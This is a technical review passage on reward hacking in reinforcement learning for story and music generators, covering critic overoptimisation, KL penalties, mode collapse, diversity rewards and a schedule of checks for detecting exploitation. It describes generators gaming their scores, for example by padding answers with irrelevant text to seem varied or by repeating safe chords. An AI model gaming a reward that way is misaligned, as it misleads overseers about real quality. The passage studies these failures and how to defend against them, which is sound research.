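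This is the most informative comparison so far, because the generator, the grader and the expert stayed the same. The main difference was whether the grader received the expert's judgement as a page of criteria or through further training. The result fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that some qualities are easier to recognise than to put into an instruction. Rubrics written for individual prompts recovered very little, but a few assessed stories for each prompt recovered about 35%. Gunjal and colleagues had found that question-specific criteria worked well in medicine, where the criteria could be based on a reference answer.

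The written assessments still helped. When Ye and Benton trained the grader on Opus's scores alone, the generator exploited it sooner. A grader that learns the reasons for a score therefore seems harder to exploit than one that learns only the score.

A small grader may be bad at applying a rubric, in which case a stronger one would narrow the gap. A more serious problem is that Opus both supplied the training data and measured the results, so recovering 100% means that Opus scored the stories as highly as it did after direct training. Readers might not agree that the stories were better, particularly since further training on Opus's scores made them too alike, and the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop. A trained grader can also copy Opus's quirks more faithfully than a rubric can, and that would count as success in this test.

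Comparing critics as judges takes much less computation because nobody has to train a generator. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) pairs a model that writes criteria with one that applies them. On the writing comparisons from *Beyond Correctness*, the pair chose the preferred text 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus. Its accuracy was 80.0% for poetry but 47.8% for scripts, which is close to chance. Such results can rule out a very poor critic, but the pairwise grader in *Writing-Zero* gave better results in training than the alternative despite judging creative writing less accurately.

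### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would give the learned score and the hand-written rules the same amount of expert time and the same number of training runs for adjusting weights and settings. In forty hours, a composer could make 2,400 comparisons of tunes at a minute each, or write a set of rules, test them on a few training runs and revise them. Jiang and colleagues built their learned critics for Bach duets but did not put similar work into their rules.

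The same effort also achieves more in some fields than in others. Romero and colleagues found rule-based critics in music but none in visual art, and they attribute this to music's better-developed theory. Good results from rules in counterpoint may therefore be little guide to how well rules would work in fields with less developed theory.

Both versions should also start from the same generator. Liu and Tang compared only hand-written rewards, but their results show how much the starting point can matter. They trained two generators that differed only in whether the reward gave partial credit, and tested them on the same 2,180 requests for tunes. The generator with partial credit met every requirement on 1,257 requests, and the other did so on 1,196. A third generator, which had trained on examples before reinforcement learning, did so on 924. That is 333 fewer than the generator with partial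 credit, a difference over five times as large as the one from changing the reward.

Equal training pressure is harder to arrange, because scores come in different units. In the earlier worked example, the patched rules gave the scale 24 points and the arch 22. Suppose a critic that scores tunes from 0 to 1 gives the scale 0.5 and the arch 0.8. In the simplified model used for the space stories, with a step size of 0.1, twenty updates multiply the odds of the tune with the higher score by

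$$e^{0.1\times 2\times 20}\approx 55 \quad\text{for the rules, and}\quad e^{0.1\times 0.3\times 20}\approx 1.8 \quad\text{for the critic.}$$

The rules would have filled the generator's output with scales before the critic had changed that output much. A listener would conclude that the rules were easier to exploit, when the generator had only been optimized more strongly for them. Dividing each score by its spread, as Liu and Tang's method does, removes most of this difference. It is safer still to compare the two versions at several points in training, matched by how far each has moved from the original generator, because the score that works better early on may work worse later.

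The judges need just as much care. Wei and colleagues' results give a small example of how scores can differ when a judge is also tied to one of the rewards. Besides human experts, they used two automatic judges: the group of models that had labelled the trained critic's data, and the judge that served as the rival reward. Among the versions that started from examples, the one trained with the critic led by 2.6 points on common greetings and 4.4 on the others according to the first judge, by 0 and 1.6 according to the second, and by 1.6 and 1.0 according to the human experts.

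For melodies, the best judges would be musicians or listeners who wrote none of the rules and supplied none of the critic's training data. They should hear whole tunes without knowing which reward score the generator was trained on, and the researchers should decide what to ask before anyone hears the results. The test should include tunes written by people and tunes the generator made before reward training, and should keep any version that sounds terrible. Jiang and colleagues were probably right that listeners would have disliked the music their rules produced, but they could have measured how much with a few hundred more votes.

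## Telling exploitation from improvement without a true score

Listeners can judge a finished generator, but a designer also has to decide during training whether to continue. The training score usually rises both when the stories are improving and when the generator is exploiting the score. Telling the two apart seems to require a true measure of quality, which nobody has for stories or melodies.

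### A definition that compares two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined the problem by comparing two reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the first function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

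If the first function is the training score and the second is the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the output worse.

A reward can be hacked when some change of policy raises its average but lowers the average of the reward it stands in for. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards rules this out in only two cases. Either one of the rewards gives every policy the same average, which makes it useless for training, or both rank all policies in the same order.

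Suppose a generator can write only three tunes.

| | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lively tune | 10 | 10 |
| Plain tune | 6 | 2 |
| Dull tune | 0 | 0 |

The score ranks the tunes correctly, but training on it can still lower their average true value. A generator that always writes the plain tune has an average true value of 6 and an average score of 2. One that writes the lively tune half the time and the dull tune half the time averages 5 on both. Training that turns the first generator into the second raises the average score from 2 to 5 and lowers the average true value from 6 to 5.

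To rule this out, the score has to reflect how much better one tune is than another, as well as which is better. A pass-or-fail score doesn't help. Suppose the lively and plain tunes pass and the dull one fails. A generator that writes the lively tune nine times in ten and the dull one otherwise scores 0.9 and has a true value of 9. A generator that always writes the plain tune scores higher, at 1, but has a true value of only 6.

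Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help either, because the same result holds for them. The result doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as the saved versions of a generator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem to show that, for most such lists, some useful score differs from the true reward without ever reversing its ranking of two policies. But reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities gradually, so it isn't confined to a finite list.

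Under the theorem, almost any score for stories is hackable, but a given training run won't necessarily go wrong. A single reversed pair makes a score hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training never comes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and suggest counting only reversals above a certain size or weighting them by how likely training is to reach them.

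### What is left when a panel replaces the true reward

The definition works for any two reward functions, so a designer could replace the true reward with a panel's average mark. It would then test whether the score and the panel's mark disagree. If the score rises and the mark falls from one version of a generator to another, at least one of the two measures has moved in the wrong direction, but the definition treats them alike, so it can't show which.

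A designer who checks a score against a panel of judges needs a reason to trust the panel more than the score. There is good reason if the panel consists of the people whose judgment the score was meant to represent and the generator has never trained on their verdicts. There is less reason to trust a panel of language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes its own three-judge panel as a stronger reference but not ground truth.

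The definition also needs a number for every story, which pairwise votes don't provide when they form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's did.

A more serious problem is that $J$ averages over outputs judged separately, so it can't reflect how tiresome the galactic stories became through repetition. A panel that reads many stories together can notice the repetition, but it is then judging something $J$ doesn't measure.

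### A large model in the role of the truth

Researchers can study exploitation more precisely by choosing a true score themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a generator against each critic and checked the results with the large model, which could score as many answers as they liked.

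They measured how far the generator had moved by the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the original ones. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the large model's average score $R$ closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score starts at zero for the original generator. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence depends only on $n$:

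$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Take invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from eight, although the small critic gives the choice from the larger set a higher score. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at $d=2.72$, where the divergence is 7.4 and the score is 1.36. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce both the gain and the loss, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not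 be safe for the other.

The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate critic, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true score.

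The gap between a critic's score and true quality can widen even as the output improves. Suppose the critic's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A story that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. Choosing higher-scoring stories still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues think quality eventually falls for a different reason, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the critic learned from.

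More training data delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation gains little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the experiments well, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But the formula ignores constant factors, so a designer can't use $\log M$ as an exact stopping point. Aouad and colleagues also haven't tested the formula with human preferences or with a generator that is actually trained.

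These experiments can't show how much a score departs from human taste, because they use another model's output as the true score. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their large model always gives the same answer the same score, and it scores each answer on its own. It was also trained in much the same way as the small critics, so they may share faults that the experiment can't detect.

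One example from the experiment shows the problem. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the small critic scored "A sponge" highest, and the large model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the critic's top-scoring answer described a tornado, and the large model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the top-scoring answer was about a pothole, and the large model gave it 0.55. The experiment defines quality by the large model's score, so the pothole counts as a better answer than the sponge.

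### An outside benchmark

The most convenient check is a benchmark that played no part in training. Baldo and colleagues concluded that their story generator was exploiting its critic because the generator's score fell on one such benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing version 3. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a generator writes three pieces for each of the benchmark's 32 prompts. A language model marks the 96 pieces against a rubric and also compares them in pairs with other models' work. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system from chess that rates players by their results against rated opponents.

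Elo ratings are awkward for tracking a training run. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, which covers a different story benchmark, notes that a model's Elo rating can change when other models join or leave the pool, even if its stories stay the same. Rubric marks from a fixed grader are easier to compare over time.

Either way, the result is a language model's opinion. The most direct evidence of how well it matches readers' opinions comes from Surge AI, which reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". If these were choices between two texts, random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. But "as little as" suggests that this was the lowest of several figures, and Surge doesn't give the others or the number of comparisons. Surge also has an interest in the result because it runs a rival benchmark with its own panel of writers.

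Its examples are more informative. In one, a user asked for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and an expert called it "excessive to the point of parody". Several human judges preferred the other response, while EQ-Bench's grader strongly preferred the overwritten one. The overwritten story lost on the rubric's criteria for avoiding verbosity and poetic overload, but it won overall because the grader preferred it on almost everything else, including originality and atmosphere.

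EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* also describes a test of which models make good graders. Each grader marked writing from 19 models on 36 criteria and was assessed partly on how well its marks correlated with those models' ratings on a general leaderboard based on users' votes. A grader can do well on this measure by recognising which models are stronger overall. It may still be unable to tell the step-100 version of one story generator from the step-200 version, since these differ much less, and perhaps mainly in how far they exploit a critic.

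The benchmark's scores also depend on its grader. Surge's criticism concerns a grader based on Claude 3.7, while Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2, which may have different weaknesses. A fall in the score is therefore a good reason to read the stories, but a rise is weaker evidence that they have improved, since WritingBench gave its highest score to a generator that had begun to write gibberish.

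### Graders from other model families

A designer can also have several language models compare new outputs with old ones. The models should come from different developers, because one related to the training grader may share its mistakes. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader from the same family as the training grader found a smaller loss of quality than an unrelated one. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half after it, the related grader passed answers that the unrelated one failed.

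Unrelated graders can reach opposite conclusions. The same researchers asked two models, without a rubric, to compare answers from before and after training. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A designer who had used only one of them would have been confident in its result, whichever one it was. Agreement among graders doesn't show that they are right either, because the language models in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study agreed closely with one another but ranked the stories in the opposite order from the experts.

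Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the generator's prompt, had it write responses, and then calculated how probable those responses were under the same generator without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the generator learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score peaked at or near the end.

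However, the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't detect a criterion that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the signal kept improving to the end, yet judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model.

### Blind readers

If the score is meant to represent readers' reactions, readers are the best check. They should compare outputs from two versions without knowing which is which and answer the question the designer recorded at the start, such as which story they would rather read aloud.

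Surge argues that people who vote after a few seconds favour polished formatting and punchy phrases. It describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, a contradiction that a quick reader misses. A generator trained on quick votes learns to please quick readers, so if more quick readers check its output, they will probably miss the same faults.

If readers have no preference between two checkpoints, each checkpoint will usually win between 43% and 57% of 200 independent comparisons. With 50 comparisons the range is 36% to 64%, which is too wide to detect most changes. An even split may also hide two groups with opposite preferences, so it helps to record who made each choice.

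### Counting words and patterns

Counting words across many outputs can reveal habits that nobody would notice in a single story. In the earlier example of a slight bias towards space stories, the first 50 updates would add about 30 such stories to every 500 outputs. A program that counts how many outputs contain each word would then put words like "spaceship" near the top of its list.

The program should use the same prompts each time, ones the generator hasn't trained on, and compare its word counts with those from before training. It can also count character names, opening words, paragraph lengths and final sentences. Among thousands of words, some will become more frequent by chance, so a person should read the list of the largest increases.

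A count doesn't show whether a change is bad. Quotation marks, for example, become more common when a generator writes more dialogue. Greater variety doesn't always mean better writing either. In one scenario of NC-Bench's *Sentence opener variety*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84%.

Counts also miss repetition that doesn't depend on particular words. A hundred stories could all end with a villain's sudden change of heart and share no unusual phrase. People or language models can look for such patterns by reading several stories together, as GLM 5.2 did when it wrote penalties for Baldo and colleagues.

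### A procedure for a training run

No single check is reliable, but the checks fail in different ways, so a designer can run the easy ones often and use the more demanding ones to confirm a warning. The schedule below would suit a run of about 200 steps. Its numbers are reasonable starting points rather than established standards.

| What to measure | How often | What counts as a warning |
|---|---|---|
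| Training score, length and KL divergence on prompts kept out of training | Every 10 steps | A sudden jump in any of them |
| Words, names and openings in 500 outputs | Every 10 steps | A pattern in at least 5% of outputs and at five times its original rate |
| Two unrelated graders, without the training rubric, comparing the newest version with the best saved one | Every 25 steps | Either grader prefers the saved version at two checks in a row |
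| Blind readers making 200 comparisons of the same two versions | Every 50 steps, and after any warning | Readers choose the saved version more than 57% of the time |

The original generator serves as the first saved version, and a later one replaces it only when readers prefer the later one.

Before training starts, the designer should test the readers and graders who will act as judges. When they compare two batches from the same generator, they should prefer each about half the time. If they can't tell a good human story from a copy with its paragraphs shuffled, their later verdicts will be of little use. The designer should also set the thresholds before training, because a bad result is tempting to explain away once a run has become expensive.

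The clearest reason to stop training is that readers prefer the saved version to the current one, even though the current one has a higher training score. The designer should then go back to the saved version. Another reason to stop is that readers split evenly between the two versions at two checks in a row while the score keeps rising. The generator is then moving further from its original behaviour without any benefit that readers notice, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments measured quality levelled off before it fell.

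Other combinations need closer examination. If the graders prefer the new version and readers don't, the generator may be exploiting a weakness that the graders share with the training score. If readers like each new story but "galactic" now appears in a third of them, the designer should show readers ten stories from each version together and ask which collection they would rather read. If readers still prefer the new collection despite the change in word frequencies, training can continue.

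None of these checks should become part of the reward, since the generator would then learn to satisfy them too. Choosing a version by its results on the checks also exploits them slightly, because the version that does best on several noisy checks probably did so partly by chance. The designer should therefore reserve some prompts and readers and use them only once, at the end, to compare the chosen version with the original generator.

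## Combining scores and limiting how hard they are pursued

A designer can use checks during a training run to decide when to stop. They can also build limits into the training itself, by penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour or by combining several scores so that a trick that raises one lowers another.

### What the KL penalty does

The usual charge is the KL penalty. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to output $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the generator gives it, and $r(x)$ its score. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

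$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first sum is the average score, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from that model is penalized.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which probabilities do best. They are

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

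where $Z$ is the constant that makes them add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into $J$. The terms in $\log p(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{q^*(x)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $q$ and $q^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match, so $q^*$ gives the highest possible value.

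Suppose the reference model writes only three tunes, and a critic scores them from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the best generator would write each tune at different values of $\beta$.

| Tune | Score | Reference model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lullaby | 0.6 | 50% | 46% | 18% | under 0.001% |
| March | 0.7 | 30% | 31% | 29% | 0.007% |
| Waltz | 0.8 | 20% | 23% | 53% | 99.993% |
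| Average score | | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

At $\beta=1$ the scores barely affect what the generator writes. At $\beta=0.01$ it writes almost nothing but waltzes, although the critic scored the waltz only slightly above the march.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this by comparing two outputs:

$$\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\,e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

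A small difference in score can therefore make a very large difference in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, an output that scores 0.1 higher than an otherwise equally likely one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. The size of this effect depends on the units of the score, because multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by ten.

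When two outputs have the same score, the formula keeps the reference model's proportions, however small $\beta$ is. A generator that wrote four marches for every polka would keep that ratio. In practice, training often narrows the output further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to answer with either 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start.

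Dymetman's explanation is that a real network usually can't reproduce the ideal probabilities, so training produces only an approximation. In one invented example, three of five outputs are acceptable, and the ideal generator writes all three regularly. One approximation nearly keeps that mixture but writes something unacceptable 7% of the time. Another writes something unacceptable only 2% of the time, but 88% of its outputs are identical. When $\beta$ is small enough, the repetitive generator scores better on the objective. A melody generator that often spoils its endings might likewise get its best score by reusing one safe ending.

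Raising $\beta$ preserves more variety but can greatly reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small model on tasks with several correct solutions. On PantryPlan, a coefficient of 0.3 preserved the original variety, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the model solved only 20.7% with the same coefficient, compared with 81.6% with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. The penalty works best when the original model is already good, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that it can otherwise hold back learning.

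### Why a score for one piece can't ask for variety

Hand-written rules and learned critics usually score one piece at a time. A generator's average score is the sum of these scores, each weighted by how often the generator writes that piece. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this average as linear in the generator's probabilities. If a lullaby, a march and a waltz all score 0.8, a generator that writes all three equally often and one that writes only the waltz both average 0.8. Improving how the critic judges single tunes would not make the average favour the more varied generator.

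The KL penalty depends on the whole set of probabilities, but it measures variety only against the reference model. If that model calls most of its heroines Elara, the penalty discourages the generator from choosing other names.

The same conflict between single works and collections appears when people write with AI. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) cites evidence that a language model's help can make individual texts seem more creative but a group's texts more alike.

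GX-Chen and colleagues measured the loss of variety on creative questions. After ordinary training with a critic, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.88, a difference well within the margin of error. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell more clearly, from 0.220 to 0.192. However, the variety of short word sequences rose, so the answers expressed more similar ideas in more varied wording.

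### Rewarding difference directly

To reward variety, a designer has to score each piece in relation to others. DARLING, a method from 2025, sorts a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt by meaning. It multiplies each response's quality score by

$$D_i=\frac{G-m_i}{G-1}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of responses with the same meaning as response $i$, including itself. Suppose five of eight stories are about a dragon and one is about a lighthouse. A dragon story with a quality score of 9 gets $9\times 3/7\approx3.9$, while the lighthouse story, with a quality score of 6, keeps all 6 points. Training now favours the lighthouse story until lighthouses become common too.

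Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, think such methods still have a basic problem, because rewarding a particular original story makes that story more likely and therefore less original. They instead train a separate model to write short guidance for each prompt, which a fixed language model then uses to write responses. They reward guidance that leads to good responses that differ from one another and from the usual ones.

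For each test prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses and counted those that were novel, good and distinct in meaning. The guidance produced an average of 22.8 such responses, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the writing model directly, one of them DARLING. It also increased the number of distinct responses from four other models by 4.5 to 10 times, with slightly higher quality scores. The counts depend on automatic measures of novelty and quality, so readers might find fewer of the responses original.

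To reward variety, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use a language model to sort each story by genre, style and tone. The reward is higher when a group of stories is spread evenly across the categories. Stories also get points for names that the others in the group don't use. If every story has a heroine called Elara and no other named character, none of them gets any points for names.

This reward has safeguards against several ways to exploit it. A story gets points for variety only if it first reaches a minimum quality score, so nonsense can't earn them just by being different. The reward also limits how much a story can gain by adding dozens of unusual names. The method raised measures of variety by more than 9% on average compared with the alternatives, while preserving overall quality. But an even spread isn't always desirable. For example, a prompt about a child's funeral probably shouldn't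 produce as many humorous stories as sombre ones.

Such guards are necessary because generators can also exploit a reward for diversity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer a question correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. The correct answer earned the quality reward, and the extra text made the responses look varied.

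GX-Chen and colleagues avoid a separate measure of variety. Their method, MARA, picks one good output $z$ as an anchor and changes the reward of every output that scores above a threshold to

$$r'(x)=r(z)+\beta\bigl(\log p(z)-\log p(x)\bigr)$$

Substituting $r'$ into the formula for $q^*$ cancels $p(x)$, so every output above the threshold becomes equally likely. On the creative questions, the average number of distinct answers rose to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty, but the measure of difference in meaning didn't recover.

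The threshold has to be reliable, because MARA discards the reference model's preferences among outputs that pass it. Sequence Tutor's network drifted away from real songs when it trained on rules alone.

### A live accompanist that repeated safe chords

Wu and colleagues' live accompaniment system (2025) combines critics, rules, a discriminator and a KL penalty. It plays chords under a melody as a musician improvises, and has to choose each chord before the musician plays the note that goes with it. Chords that suit many possible notes are therefore a safe choice.

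The coherence part of the reward averages eight matching critics, which score how well the melody and the chords go together. Four of them receive only the rhythm. Four hand-written rules subtract points when the accompanist

- writes a chord sequence in an invalid format,
- falls silent for more than 4% of the time while the melody is playing, after a short grace period,
- stops before the melody does, or
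- plays the same chord more than four times in a row.

The discriminator sees only the chords. During a warm-up phase covering the accompanist's first 200 updates, the researchers updated the discriminator once for every five accompanist updates. In the second phase, they skipped discriminator updates whenever the accompanist was struggling to score well with it. In a run of 1,000 accompanist updates, the discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the second.

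The reference model in the KL penalty had access to the whole melody, because earlier work had failed to train a good accompanist using the original generator as the reference. Training also included a small bonus for spreading probability over more chords. The next table compares results with and without the discriminator. Harmony is the share of melody time in which the note belongs to the current chord. Variety estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of chord sequences. The last two columns are for a collection of songs that the accompanist hadn't trained on.

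| Chords | Harmony | Variety | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reward training without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reward training with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Without the discriminator, the accompanist repeated a few safe chords, despite the KL penalty, the bonus and the rule against repetition, which allows two chords to alternate forever. Adding the discriminator restored most of the lost variety and slightly improved the harmony. Repeating the training three times gave a similar difference in variety, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The discriminator probably helped because it kept adapting, so overused progressions earned less reward.

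The result doesn't show that every KL penalty would fail. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which is so low that small differences in score can outweigh almost any difference in probability under the reference model. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety, perhaps with some loss of harmony. The variety measure also uses a network from one of the coherence critics, so it isn't fully independent of the reward.

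Twelve experienced musicians then played with three versions without knowing which was which: one trained only on prediction, one from the earlier ReaLchords system, and one with the discriminator. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The version with the discriminator had the highest average rating on all three questions. The musicians rated it significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept repeating the same two chords.

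These ratings can't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ReaLchords had also trained on only one of the three song collections and lacked the bonus for spreading probability. The musicians didn't try the otherwise identical version without a discriminator. The simulations are better evidence of the discriminator's effect.

In another simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced the human melody with a program trained to adapt to its partner. The accompanist trained only on prediction then did as well as the full system in harmony (0.650 against 0.648) and better in variety (18.1 against 12.9). The adaptive partner apparently made up for the accompanist's weaknesses. When this accompanist played with the musicians, it scored lower in harmony than the other two versions.

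The system also needed its hand-written rules. When the researchers removed all four, the accompanist's output was too badly formed for them to measure its harmony or variety. Restoring only the format rule fixed this, but the harmony and variety scores stayed slightly below those of the full system.

### Putting requirements before quality

A request for writing often combines checkable requirements with a wish for good writing. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and contain no more than 15 words. The paper's writing critic gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke these requirements and 8.9 to one that met them, so training on the critic alone would favour the wrong slogan.

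RLMR adds a checker, a language model that lists the requirements in a request and decides whether a response meets all of them. For each group of responses to the same request, RLMR calculates a penalty large enough to push every response that fails the check below the group's average. Averaging the checker's score with the score for writing quality could let a well-written response make up for a missed requirement.

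Suppose the critic gives three slogans 9, 8 and 2, and only the one with 8 fails the check. The average is 6.3, so ordinary training would make the failing slogan more likely. If $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ the highest score among those that fail, and $\gamma$ the required distance below the new average, the penalty has to be at least

$$\delta=\frac{n(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

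With $\gamma=1$, this is $(3\times9-19)/2=4$. The scores become 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5, so training now favours only the first slogan. The failing slogan still scores higher than the dull one that met the requirements. If every response in a group fails, RLMR leaves the group out.

Liao and colleagues compared several ways of training the same language model. In the table, a win means that Claude 4 Opus preferred the model's response to the one human experts had chosen as the best from six strong models. The other columns show results on two instruction-following tests.

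| Reward | Wins | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 3.9% | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| Writing critic alone | 8.0% | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| Checker alone | 1.2% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 86.7% | 79.0% |

Training on the critic alone improved the writing but made the model worse at following instructions, and its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens (words or fragments of words). Training on the checker alone left it with almost no wins. RLMR did better than the simple average on all three measures. Part of its lead came from filtering out groups that offered little to learn from, since its share of wins was 9.3% without the full filter.

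The human evidence is less clear. In comparisons on 200 requests, people preferred RLMR to the critic-only model 45.5% of the time and to the simple average 33.5% of the time, with ties allowed. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which doesn't match either figure.

The checker also treats every failure alike, so a reply to a patient's letter that omits one required phrase fails as completely as one that ignores the whole request. Liao and colleagues chose this because they consider partial compliance useless in practice. They may be right about a word limit on a printed advertisement, but an editor would often accept a superb story that ran ten words over.

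### Using several critics

A KL penalty doesn't correct a critic's mistakes, and it penalizes changes that improve the writing as well as those that worsen it. Another approach is to combine the scores of several critics, as RL-Duet did for Bach duets. Suppose three critics give a story 9, 3 and 3. The average is 5, but the median is 3, and subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives about 2.2. Using either of these lower scores would limit the benefit of fooling one critic.

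In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on summaries and chatbot answers. They trained critics that differed only in their random starting points and in the samples of text they learned from. The critics were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two critics pretrained separately on general text ranked a different response first out of 16 more than half the time.

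Combining five critics improved the selection of summaries of Reddit posts. A larger critic scored each selected summary against one from the original generator. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when using a single critic, 87.3% when using five critics that shared their initial training, and 90% when using five that didn't. The larger critic had learned from the same preference data and may have shared some of the smaller critics' faults. Ratings from a language model that hadn't trained on that data showed more exploitation after reinforcement learning.

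The critics also had some errors in common. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against all five critics, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the researchers used critics of factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

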